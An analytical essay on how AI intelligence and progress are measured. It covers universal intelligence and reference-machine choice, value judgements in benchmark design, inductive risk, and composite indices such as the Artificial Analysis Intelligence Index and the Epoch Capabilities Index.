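Here Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of agent π, the sum runs over all environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a trillion random digits have high complexity because there is usually no way to produce them that is much shorter than listing them.

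Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment of complexity 2 has a weight of 1/4, and one of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024. These weights match the probability of producing a program by tossing a coin for each bit, since a particular ten-bit program comes up on average once in 1,024 attempts.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. On intelligence tests, 10 is the correct answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

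The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it does well in only one environment, chess, which is complex enough to have a small weight. A basic program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher because it can learn a little in many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with past observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate K exactly, so practical tests need substitutes, such as how well a system compresses text.

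Legg and Hutter point out that the no-free-lunch theorems do not apply here because the weights are not uniform. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some learning methods beat others once a preference for simplicity replaces the uniform prior. Wolpert replies that such work assumes a particular prior and then finds that some methods suit it, which is consistent with his theorems.

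In the terms of the first section, 2^(−K) replaces the probability that a task will come up, and the limit of 1 on total reward makes complete success worth the same in every environment. Both are substantial assumptions. A program that simulated a hospital's patients would be far longer than one for noughts and crosses, so the hospital would have almost no weight. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a human would score much higher than some machine-learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for processing human sensory information.

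### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure it on a reference machine, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine can raise the complexity K of any environment by no more than the length of a fixed translation program, which lets one machine run programs written for the other. But even a difference of a few bits can reverse a ranking.

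Suppose a maze has complexity 2 and a card game has complexity 10 on one machine, and these values are swapped on a second machine. Agent P's expected reward is 0.5 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, while agent Q's is 0.4 and 0.9. The table includes only these two environments.

| Machine | Weight of maze | Weight of card game | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 1/1,024 | 0.125 | 0.101 |
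| Second | 1/1,024 | 1/4 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

On the first machine, P scores higher than Q, although its lead in the maze is only an eighth of Q's lead in the card game. On the second machine, Q scores almost nine times as much as P. Each task's complexity differs by 8 bits between the two machines, which changes the maze's weight from 256 times the card game's to 1/256 of it.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a change of reference machine could reorder agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can bring any computable policy (any rule for choosing actions that a computer could follow) arbitrarily close to the highest score any agent can get. They construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference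 machine that gives this environment most of the weight. With that machine, even a policy of always doing nothing can score as almost maximally intelligent, because every alternative risks losing all future reward.

The same construction can also make AIXI perform badly, because AIXI plans using a reference machine. With the machine just described, AIXI follows the chosen policy as long as the expected reward it calculates for that policy is above a tiny threshold. If the policy is very bad, AIXI's score, measured with an ordinary reference machine, falls close to the minimum.

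Evaluators can also keep AIXI fixed and change the machine they use to score it. Leike and Hutter describe an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If that environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly notes that, in general, an evaluator can choose a machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on any one environment. That environment then has nearly the power of the dictating task in Arrow's theorem.

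Comparing systems by dominance needs no weights, but it also fails to rank them when every possible task is included. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy dominates another across all computable environments, because wherever two policies first choose different actions, some environment gives full reward for one choice and none for the other.

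### Do natural machines differ little?

One reply is that these machines are contrived and ordinary ones would give similar rankings. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly capable agents. They also found that the ranking of the simple agents they analysed was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

The reply is more convincing for prediction than for scoring. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, because a long run of data eventually outweighs the starting assumptions. But the weights in a universal intelligence score are fixed, and testing an agent for longer does not change them. Data may not correct AIXI's starting assumptions either because, as Leike and Hutter explain, an agent that expects disaster from any experiment never collects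 the evidence that would show it was wrong.

No one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from an agreed reference machine, but someone has to choose that machine. This rule may also admit bad machines. If AIXI abandons its policy when the reward falls below 0.001, Leike and Hutter's machine needs a translator of at most 10 bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the policy, but that description can be short if the policy is a simple one such as "do nothing".

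In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness turned the definition into a working test. They generated random programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, and used each as an environment. They expected the choice of language to matter, though perhaps not enough to make the test useless. Lisp, which is built around lists, would favour agents that handle lists well, while Prolog would favour agents that handle logical rules. Simple languages would emphasise small abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. Because Legg and Veness used only one simple language, their results don't show how much the ranking of agents would change with a very different one.

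They also considered a complex machine that closely resembles the real world, so that an environment's weight would reflect how likely an agent is to meet it. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) goes further and proposes the universe itself as the reference machine. This would make the weights relevant, but only by building in knowledge of which tasks come up, and evaluators turned to universal intelligence to avoid supplying that knowledge. Without it, evaluators can at most try several reasonable machines and check whether the ranking stays the same. If it does, the result is robust for those machines, but evaluators still have to justify choosing them.

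### Efficiency and difficulty

Two other approaches state more of their assumptions openly. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill, instead of how much skill it has. His definition, quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, makes efficiency relative to a stated range of tasks and accounts for priors, experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors here are knowledge built into the system before it starts, not a prior over tasks. Experience is the practice the system has had, and generalising is harder the less the test resembles that practice.

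Suppose two systems both solve 80% of a set of new puzzles, one after seeing ten examples and the other after seeing a million. They would get the same benchmark score, but the system that needed ten would score higher on Chollet's measure, provided its designers had not built the answers in. An evaluator who uses this measure has to specify which tasks count, what each system knew at the start and how much practice it had. The last two are hard to establish for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. The evaluator still needs weights to combine efficiency on different tasks into one number. A user who wants a contract translated may not care how many examples the system needed to learn the language.

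Chollet accepts that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call limited generality a contradiction in terms, and propose measuring how quickly a system adapts to important new tasks. Their measure doesn't claim to cover every task, but someone has to decide which tasks are important.

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo uses complexity to measure how difficult test questions are. Legg and Hutter describe his C-Test, which asks for missing letters in sequences. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g, because the sequence alternates between one series that goes back one letter at a time and another that goes forward two. The test measures complexity by a program's running time as well as its length, which makes it possible to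 calculate. Each question also has one explanation that is much simpler than the alternatives, so the choice of reference machine matters less.

When a system has to act as well as predict, a task's difficulty can differ from its complexity. Legg and Hutter give the example of a very complex environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does, so even doing nothing is a perfect strategy. They suggest that a problem is difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. Evaluators who grade tasks this way can report success separately at each level of difficulty, so readers can see whether a new system has improved on hard tasks or only on easy ones. This approach makes explicit how difficulty is defined, what kind of problem is tested, and which machine is used to measure complexity. It does not establish how often tasks of each difficulty arise or how much they matter.

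### Equal weights depend on the categories

If an evaluator weights the main categories of task equally, the result depends on where one category ends and the next begins, even if equal weights seem the fairest choice without a neutral theory. In the first section's example, the new system scored 80 on coding, 55 on medical advice and 57 on translation, and the old one scored 60 on all three. With equal weights, the new system averages 64 and the old one 60.

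Now suppose the evaluators split medical advice into diagnosis and treatment, and the new system scores 55 on both. Medicine's share of the total weight rises from a third to a half, and the new system's average falls to 61.75. If the evaluators instead split medical advice into four categories and the new system scores 55 on each, its average is 59.5 and the old system scores higher. Neither system has changed, and the evaluators have weighted every category equally throughout.

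Averaging within broad domains first, as *AlphaEval* does, stops the number of tasks in a domain from affecting its weight. The evaluators still have to decide whether medicine is one domain or several. They could merge categories if systems score similarly on them, but tasks with similar scores can have very different consequences.

The problem remains even when there are no named categories. Suppose a benchmark covers tasks that take a person between 15 minutes and 8 hours, and its designers want to treat all lengths equally. If they weight each hour equally, tasks under 4 hours get just under half the total weight. If they weight each doubling of length equally (15 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to an hour, and so on), the same tasks get four fifths. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that philosophers and statisticians have long abandoned the idea that a uniform prior is the objective way to express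 ignorance. Some decision rules don't require agreed probabilities.

Two attempts to average over everything reach different results because they give equal weight to different things. Wolpert and Macready's theorem weights every possible problem equally, and all methods then perform the same on average. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) defends a uniform prior over computer programs instead, because a program may have generated the problem. Many programs can generate the same problem, and simple problems have more short programs that generate them, so equal weights on programs produce unequal weights on problems. Methods that look for simple patterns then perform better on average.

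## Where do value judgements enter the choice of a metric?

There is no neutral way to weight tasks, so the people who design a metric have to decide what matters. They also make value judgements when they choose which tasks to test, what counts as success, who grades the answers, how heavily to penalise each kind of mistake, and how to add up gains and losses to different people.

### Values in the design of a test

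SuperGLUE's designers picked eight tasks to measure progress towards general understanding of English. The designers of HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, started from uses of language models that matter to society, and included a task that SuperGLUE lacks, detecting toxic (hateful or abusive) language. A model that gets better only at this task has improved on HELM's tasks but not on SuperGLUE's. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) compares the two benchmarks and argues that choosing tasks means choosing which abilities to encourage.

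Image-recognition benchmarks usually count an answer as right when the system names the object in the picture. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that computers rely on texture much more than people do, and that changes too small for a person to see can alter the answers of popular systems. A system that became much less sensitive to such changes would score no higher for it on a benchmark that uses only the original pictures. Designers who leave this sensitivity out of their definition of success have judged, perhaps without noticing, that it doesn't matter.

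People disagree about whether a remark is abusive, and their judgements can depend on where they live. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for toxic output from language models, relies on an automatic scoring service called Perspective API. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how researchers came to accept this service as the standard despite its biases. If the service scores one community's ordinary slang as abuse, a model that learns to avoid the slang will look less toxic.

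A metric also gives each kind of error a weight. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients have a rare disease. System A classifies everyone as healthy, while system B finds nine of the ten cases but wrongly flags 40 healthy people. A's accuracy is 99% and B's is 95.9%, because accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. On recall, the share of real cases found, A scores zero and B scores 90%. If we count only the harm from errors, B is better when a missed case is more than 40/9, or about 4.4, times as bad as a false alarm. Deciding whether it is that much worse requires a value judgement about harm to patients.

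Another value judgement is how to weigh gains for some people against losses for others. Suppose a speech-recognition service has 900 users with a common accent and 100 with a rare one. An update raises its accuracy from 80% to 85% for the first group and lowers it from 60% to 50% for the second.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average over users | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| Average over the two groups | 70.0 | 67.5 |
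| Score of the worse-off group | 60.0 | 50.0 |

Averaging over users lets small gains for many people outweigh larger losses for a few, which a utilitarian could accept. Judging by the worse-off group is closer to the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities must benefit those who have least. More data on the two accents would make the six numbers more precise, but would not show which row to use.

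### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme had to make similar choices for its Human Development Index, which has ranked countries on life expectancy, education and income since 1990. The index was originally the arithmetic mean of three component scores. In 2010 the programme switched to the geometric mean, so that a high score on one component would no longer make up for a low score on another at a constant rate.

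The economist Martin Ravallion, in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), worked out what the new rule implied about the value of a longer life. He asked how much extra yearly income per person would raise a country's index by as much as one more year of life expectancy. In the 2010 index, the life-expectancy score runs from 0 at 20 years to 1 at 83.2 years. The income score rises with the logarithm of income, from 0 at $163 to 1 at $108,211. With an arithmetic mean of these scores, a year of life is worth about a tenth of average income in every country. With the geometric mean, its value in dollars is

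*Y* × ln(*Y* / 163) / (*L* − 20)

where *Y* is income per person and *L* is life expectancy. Zimbabwe had an income of about $176 and a life expectancy of about 47 years. A year of life there would be worth about $18 under the arithmetic mean, but Ravallion's figure under the new index was $0.51. In the richest countries it was almost $9,000.

A change meant to stop income from making up for poor health had therefore made health count for almost nothing in the poorest country. Zimbabwe's income was just above the $163 floor, so its income score was close to zero and a small rise in income greatly increased the geometric mean. With a floor of $100, the value of a year of life would have been about $3.70. Defenders of the index replied that it measures people's capabilities, not their welfare, so nobody should read its trade-offs as prices for human life. But a government trying to climb the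 ranking would still face those trade-offs. Ravallion accepted that any such index needs difficult value judgements, and asked the designers to make the trade-offs explicit. The designers of an AI benchmark could do this by publishing how many points on one task make up for the loss of a point on another, at the scores current systems get.

### How much evidence is enough?

After designers choose a metric, someone has to decide whether the results are strong enough to support a claim of improvement. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that decisions like this are partly ethical. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that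 a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

The argument can be put as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a new AI system is better than the old one. Wrongly adopting it would cost *A*, and wrongly keeping the old one would cost *K*. Adopting the new system has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *K*)

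If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p* only has to be above 50%. If wrongly adopting the system would be nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, as it might be for a system that handles emergency calls, *p* has to be above 90%. Two evaluators who weigh the mistakes differently can therefore reach different verdicts from the same test results without either making an error.

One objection is that scientists could report the probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this probability is right. His reply is not very convincing, because it doesn't show that the report has to depend on the same ethical stakes as the final decision. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends a stronger version for scientists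 who advise policymakers.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas answers the objection better by arguing that scientists take inductive risks long before they calculate a probability. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists classified the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote. Counting borderline growths as tumours protects the public but risks needless regulation, while counting them as harmless risks leaving the public unprotected. An official who receives only the final count cannot tell how the pathologists handled the borderline cases.

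Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not help much, because borderline cases were concentrated at the higher doses, where signs of liver poisoning also revealed the dose.

Graders of AI systems face the same difficulty. Suppose an old model gives 70 clearly correct and 5 borderline answers to 100 medical questions, and a new model gives 68 and 12. A strict grader who rejects every borderline answer scores the old model higher, by 70 to 68. A lenient grader who accepts them all scores the new model higher, by 80 to 75. Choosing between the graders requires judging whether it is worse to pass a harmful answer or to fail a useful one. Regulators who tie rules to test results must similarly weigh false alarms against misses.

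### Words that contain an evaluation

Inductive risk shrinks as evidence accumulates, but some value judgements would remain even with unlimited evidence. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls an empirical claim mixed if the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgement. One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists variously define well-being as a favourable balance of emotions, satisfaction with one's life, or flourishing, and choosing one of these definitions means taking a view of what is good for people.

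"The new model is more helpful" is a mixed claim too. Suppose an angry user asks for a resignation letter. The old model suggests waiting a day, and the new one writes the letter. The new model is more helpful if helping means doing what the user asks, but perhaps less helpful if helping means serving the user's long-term interests. Testing both models on more requests like this would not settle which definition is right.

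The definition also limits what researchers can find. Alexandrova notes that a life-satisfaction survey could never identify someone who complains constantly but is doing well. Similarly, a leaderboard based on users' votes cannot identify a model whose answers benefit users who dislike them.

Alexandrova would keep mixed claims in science, but she warns of two dangers. Researchers commit "imposition" when they apply a standard that the people they study have good reason to reject, and "inattention" when they fail to notice that they have made a value judgement. Inattention may be common in AI research. Branford and Kraft cite a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks for language models, which found that more than half either used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or did not define it.

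### The comparison with IQ tests

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li apply similar reasoning to intelligence, which they call a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone intelligent describes their abilities and also praises them. The two researchers compare how psychologists and AI researchers build tests, rather than asking whether machines think as people do.

Designers of IQ tests and AI benchmarks both have to decide which tasks belong in the test. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to identify schoolchildren with learning difficulties, and that purpose shaped what they counted as intelligence. Some psychologists have tried to avoid the choice by defining intelligence statistically, as whatever common factor explains why scores on different mental tests are correlated. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that this doesn't settle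 how to define narrower abilities such as working memory, or which results are worth pursuing.

Psychologists defend IQ tests by showing that scores predict health, education and success at work, outcomes they chose because people care about them. An AI researcher who wants a benchmark to predict performance elsewhere likewise has to choose which uses matter. A test that predicts how well a model writes software may be a poor guide to how well it serves speakers of a minority dialect.

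The comparison also covers how tests can help make their own results come true. If a school gives more resources to pupils with high scores, those pupils may do better later partly because of the resources. Benchmarks can have a similar effect on AI research. When one kind of model scores well, it attracts money, software and researchers, and then scores better still. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li say we don't know whether Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty as explicit probabilities, would have matched neural networks with the same investment. This limits what the scores can prove, but it isn't evidence that Bayesian models would have done as well. The effect on AI research also depends on funders and developers, who can choose to back a low-scoring method, whereas a child has little control over which class a school assigns them to.

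Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li still think that part of the process should be value-neutral. In their view, ethical and political values should inform the choice of tasks and standards of evidence, but only considerations that bear on the truth should then determine the results. A designer may include medical questions because health matters, but should not change a model's score because a charity made it.

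### Who sets the tests

The people who set a widely used test make these choices for everyone who relies on it. Branford and Kraft analyse this power using the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression, and argue that four of her five forms of it occur in AI benchmarking:

- Exploitation: many researchers work to raise scores on public benchmarks, but well-funded companies gain most from the results.
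- Marginalisation: researchers who cannot afford the computing power, or who work on less widely supported languages, get little recognition.
- Powerlessness: users and even skilled researchers have little say over the tests that guide their decisions.
- Cultural imperialism: one group's standards pass for universal ones.

Some of Branford and Kraft's evidence is about who writes the questions. An earlier study by Kraft and two colleagues found that several of the 20 question-answering benchmarks it examined had too many questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular benchmarks. Branford and Kraft also discuss FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems created by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for it, and the two organisations kept this secret until OpenAI released its o3 model, which it promoted partly by citing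 the model's FrontierMath score. OpenAI had promised not to train the model on the problems, but only verbally.

Branford and Kraft do not think that most researchers mean harm. They call the injustice avoidable because the most powerful companies could change the system and have not. Their examples show that control is concentrated, but not how much this has changed research, since nobody knows what the field would have built with different tests. Branford and Kraft are also sceptical of claims that AI reasons like humans, but their argument about power doesn't depend on this, because a benchmark can measure a real and impressive ability and still leave out the abilities that other people need.

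Their remedy is to let more people take part in evaluation and to test systems for particular places and uses. Alexandrova takes a similar view of her own field in *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, where she writes that its legitimacy depends on making value judgements openly, including the relevant parties and attending to conflicts of values, rather than on finding the one right definition. Letting the public vote on chatbots' answers meets only part of this standard, because voters choose between two answers but have no say in what the leaderboard is for.

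### Choosing test questions by workers' preferences

One way to make the values explicit is to build them into a formula. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting benchmark questions by their link to human welfare, while allowing for how AI companies will respond. In its model, a designer publishes the weights, and a company then decides how much effort to put into raising its score. That effort is costly and its results are uncertain.

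With a single question, let *w* be the value to society of better performance on it and *v* its weight in the benchmark. The lab puts in more effort when *v* is higher, so performance rises by *xv*, where *x* measures how easy the question is to improve on. The effort costs *xv*²/2. The uncertainty costs the lab a further *rsv*²/2, where *s* is the variance of the results and *r* is how much the lab dislikes risk. The designer chooses *v* to maximise the benefit minus both costs:

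*wxv* − *xv*²/2 − *rsv*²/2

The best weight is

*v* = *wx* / (*x* + *rs*)

The weight equals the social value if results are perfectly predictable and is lower otherwise. Suppose *x* is 1 for two questions. One has a social value of 1 and a risk term *rs* of 1, and the other has a social value of 3 and a risk term of 5. Both get a weight of 0.5, even though the second is three times as valuable. For many questions, the full model uses matrices to account for training that improves results on several at once.

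To estimate social value, Haupt and colleagues used WORKBank, a survey in which 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to automate tasks in their jobs and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. They grouped the tasks into 24 work activities, such as scheduling or interpreting information for others. They then used a language model, which they checked against human judgements, to pick the five activities most closely related to each question in OLMES, a collection of benchmarks that includes MMLU. They used two families of small models to estimate how easy questions are to improve on and how noisy the results are.

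Only 6% of the links between questions and work activities, weighted by strength, went to activities where workers welcomed both automation and AI assistance, while 27–29% went to activities where they wanted little or no AI involvement. In a sample of 317 questions scored for automation and assistance, a general-knowledge question dominated every one of the 52 mathematics questions on those two criteria.

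The cost of improvement also varied. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the cheapest method for half of the questions, at a median cost of about $8,500. More pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, was cheapest for 14%, at a median of about $250,000. Haupt and colleagues infer that equal weights would steer labs towards the cheap improvements. They also found that results varied more between training runs on some benchmarks than on others. After adjusting for difficulty, they found that HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, was about three times as noisy as MMLU.

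The mathematics result depends heavily on the values and methods used to produce it. Mathematics questions scored low because the language model linked them to activities such as processing information, where workers were less keen on AI, so the low score doesn't show that mathematical ability has little social value. Haupt and colleagues say their measure leaves out consumers, firms, students, scientific users, safety and long-run innovation. A measure based on economic output would reflect different priorities.

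Other value judgements are less visible. The activity ranked first for each question counts twice as much as the second and five times as much as the fifth. The model also subtracts a lab's costs from the benefits to society one for one, so a loss to a company cancels an equal gain to workers. The use of small AI models is another limitation, because costs and noise may be very different for leading systems. Haupt and colleagues have not yet calculated a final set of weights, so their work is better suited to finding weak questions than to ranking AI systems.

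### Can a conditional claim be value-free?

Haupt and colleagues say that mathematics questions do worse under their pro-worker criterion, and a reader can accept this without being pro-worker. Some philosophers think that making claims relative to a standard in this way is how to keep values out of science in general. In 1961 Ernest Nagel distinguished between endorsing a standard and judging how far something meets it. An evaluator who follows his approach would say that a new model is more helpful if helping means doing what the user asks, rather than just that it is more helpful. The first section's claim that the new system is better for anyone who gives coding enough weight has the same form.

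Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose the definition that follows the "if". Researchers could use the definition of the community they study, but its members will disagree. They could study every definition, but there are too many. They could leave values to philosophers or democratic bodies, but value judgements arise throughout a study, and researchers learn about what matters from the facts they collect. For example, psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to children's well-being because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions.

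In *Values in science*, Peters (2020) answers each objection. Researchers can report how many people in the community hold each definition, or pick a definition because nobody has studied it yet. Those who decide about values can consult researchers, and would be doing their job badly if they ignored the findings. Peters adds that conditional claims guard against both of Alexandrova's dangers, because researchers state the definition openly and don't present it as the correct one.

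Peters's defence works for the claim itself, because people with opposed values can check the same conditional claim and agree on whether it is true. Those who reject its weights can apply their own to published task scores, but they can't put weight on a task that nobody tested. They also can't undo a grader's decisions about borderline answers unless the evaluators publish the answers. Inductive risk remains too, because "better, given these weights" is an estimate from a limited number of questions, and someone has to decide how sure to be before acting on it.

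The user also has to decide whether to accept the condition. Suppose evaluators tell a hospital that a model is better than its current one if diagnosis has at least 60% of the weight. They have left the hospital to judge how much diagnosis matters compared with, say, writing letters to patients, and it can't conclude that it should switch until it has done so.

Stating a condition does even less to limit a metric's effect on developers. In Haupt and colleagues' model, the lab responds to the published weights, whatever caveats come with them. The designers of a popular leaderboard may describe equal weights as one option among many, but labs that want to come first will still train their models to do well under equal weights. The designers therefore need to justify those weights by their likely effect on what labs build, even if every claim on the leaderboard is conditional and true.

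## What do the main composite measures of AI progress assume?

Four well-known measures of AI progress take their weights from different sources: an evaluator's judgement, a statistical model, the time people need for the same work, and wage statistics. They can therefore disagree about the same AI systems without anyone having made a mistake.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories. The company sets the weights by hand and gives each category 25%.

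| Category | Benchmark | What models do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office assignments that end in finished files | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Automating work in business software | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answering questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changing real open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through a computer's command line | 66 | 10% |
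| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on the command line | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalling facts without inventing any | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Very hard questions in many subjects | 1,000 | 10% |

The index's weights make more sense as a judgement that its four categories matter equally than as a count of what people ask for, although Artificial Analysis describes the index as reflecting real-world use today. Coding has a quarter of the weight, between its 4.6% share of ChatGPT requests and its 35% share of Claude.ai conversations (see the first section). Research physics has a tenth, surely far more than its share of requests to any provider.

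The weight of a single task varies widely within the categories. CritPt and HLE-Diamond each make up 10% of the index, but CritPt has 40 problems and HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, so one physics problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. The index leaves out the 30 of CritPt's original 70 problems that seven leading models solved on all five attempts, so failing some of those would not lower a new model's score.

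Several of the scoring rules give no credit for partly successful work. An attempt at a FrontierCode task gets zero if it fails any check that a software maintainer would require it to pass before accepting it. An AutomationBench task gets zero if the model breaks a safety rule while completing it. A model's work could therefore get much closer to acceptable without its score changing.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* says that the index mainly covers text in English. The company tests images, speech and other languages separately, and gives no weight in the index to its medical benchmarks or to cost. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with a score of 58 and cost $10.04 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and cost $1.27. Both models' results are for the highest effort setting, which lets a model do the most work before it answers. At low effort, Opus 5.5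 scores 35.

### Reweighting the launch results

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second at launch with 57, one point behind Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 was 4 points ahead of it on FrontierCode and 4 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. Each percentage point of weight moved from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science therefore cuts Opus 5.5's lead by 0.08 points. The table shows the effect of moving all 15 percentage points.

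| Model | FrontierCode | Terminal-Bench-Science | Published index | Reweighted index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 59 | 58 | 59.95 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42 | 63 | 57 | 60.15 |

The change cuts Opus 5.5's lead by 1.2 points, which is about enough to put Astra first. We can't be sure it would, because the published scores are whole numbers and the true lead before the change could be anything between 0 and 2 points. Moving all of FrontierCode's weight is a large change that leaves coding with 10% of the index and science with 40%. A university laboratory might have reason to weight the index this way, though a software company wouldn't.

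Both models had lost their places by November 2026, when the company ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

### What changed between versions 4.3 and 5

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its "weights" are the numbers it learned in training, not how much each task counts in the index. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 of the index and 12 points behind in version 5, with the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 46.

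Four benchmarks account for about 11 of those 12 points. Kimi scored 25 points less than Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science (3.75 points after weighting), 31 less on HLE-Diamond (3.1), 16 less on CritPt (1.6) and at least 18 less on FrontierCode (at least 2.7). Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode are new to the index in version 5, and HLE-Diamond and CritPt are revised versions of older tests. On the remaining five benchmarks, the two models' advantages nearly cancel out, and Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

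Part of the wider gap may come from the scale. Version 5 spreads scores out more. The difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest effort settings grew from 10 points to 20, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's grew from 20 to 29. If all differences had grown in the same proportions, a gap of 3 points would have become 4 to 6, still well short of 12.

Another possible reason is that private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. But Kimi's widest gaps were on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private. It seems more likely that version 5 gives more weight to things Kimi is worse at. Much of the difference between the two gaps comes from the new choice of tests, but a reader who saw only the gaps could easily conclude that open-weight models had fallen behind. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress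 Index on the same day to follow models over time on one scale.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Nobody sets the weights of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by hand. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks with a statistical model adapted from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. The method assumes that each AI model has a single level of ability, much as a chess player has a rating. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the expected score is

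score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the slope and *e* is about 2.718. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how fast the score changes as ability moves away from that point. Epoch AI gives an example with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4.

| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
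|---|---|---|
| At an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| At an ECI of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| At an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

The equation makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common, which matters because most models have results on only a few. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

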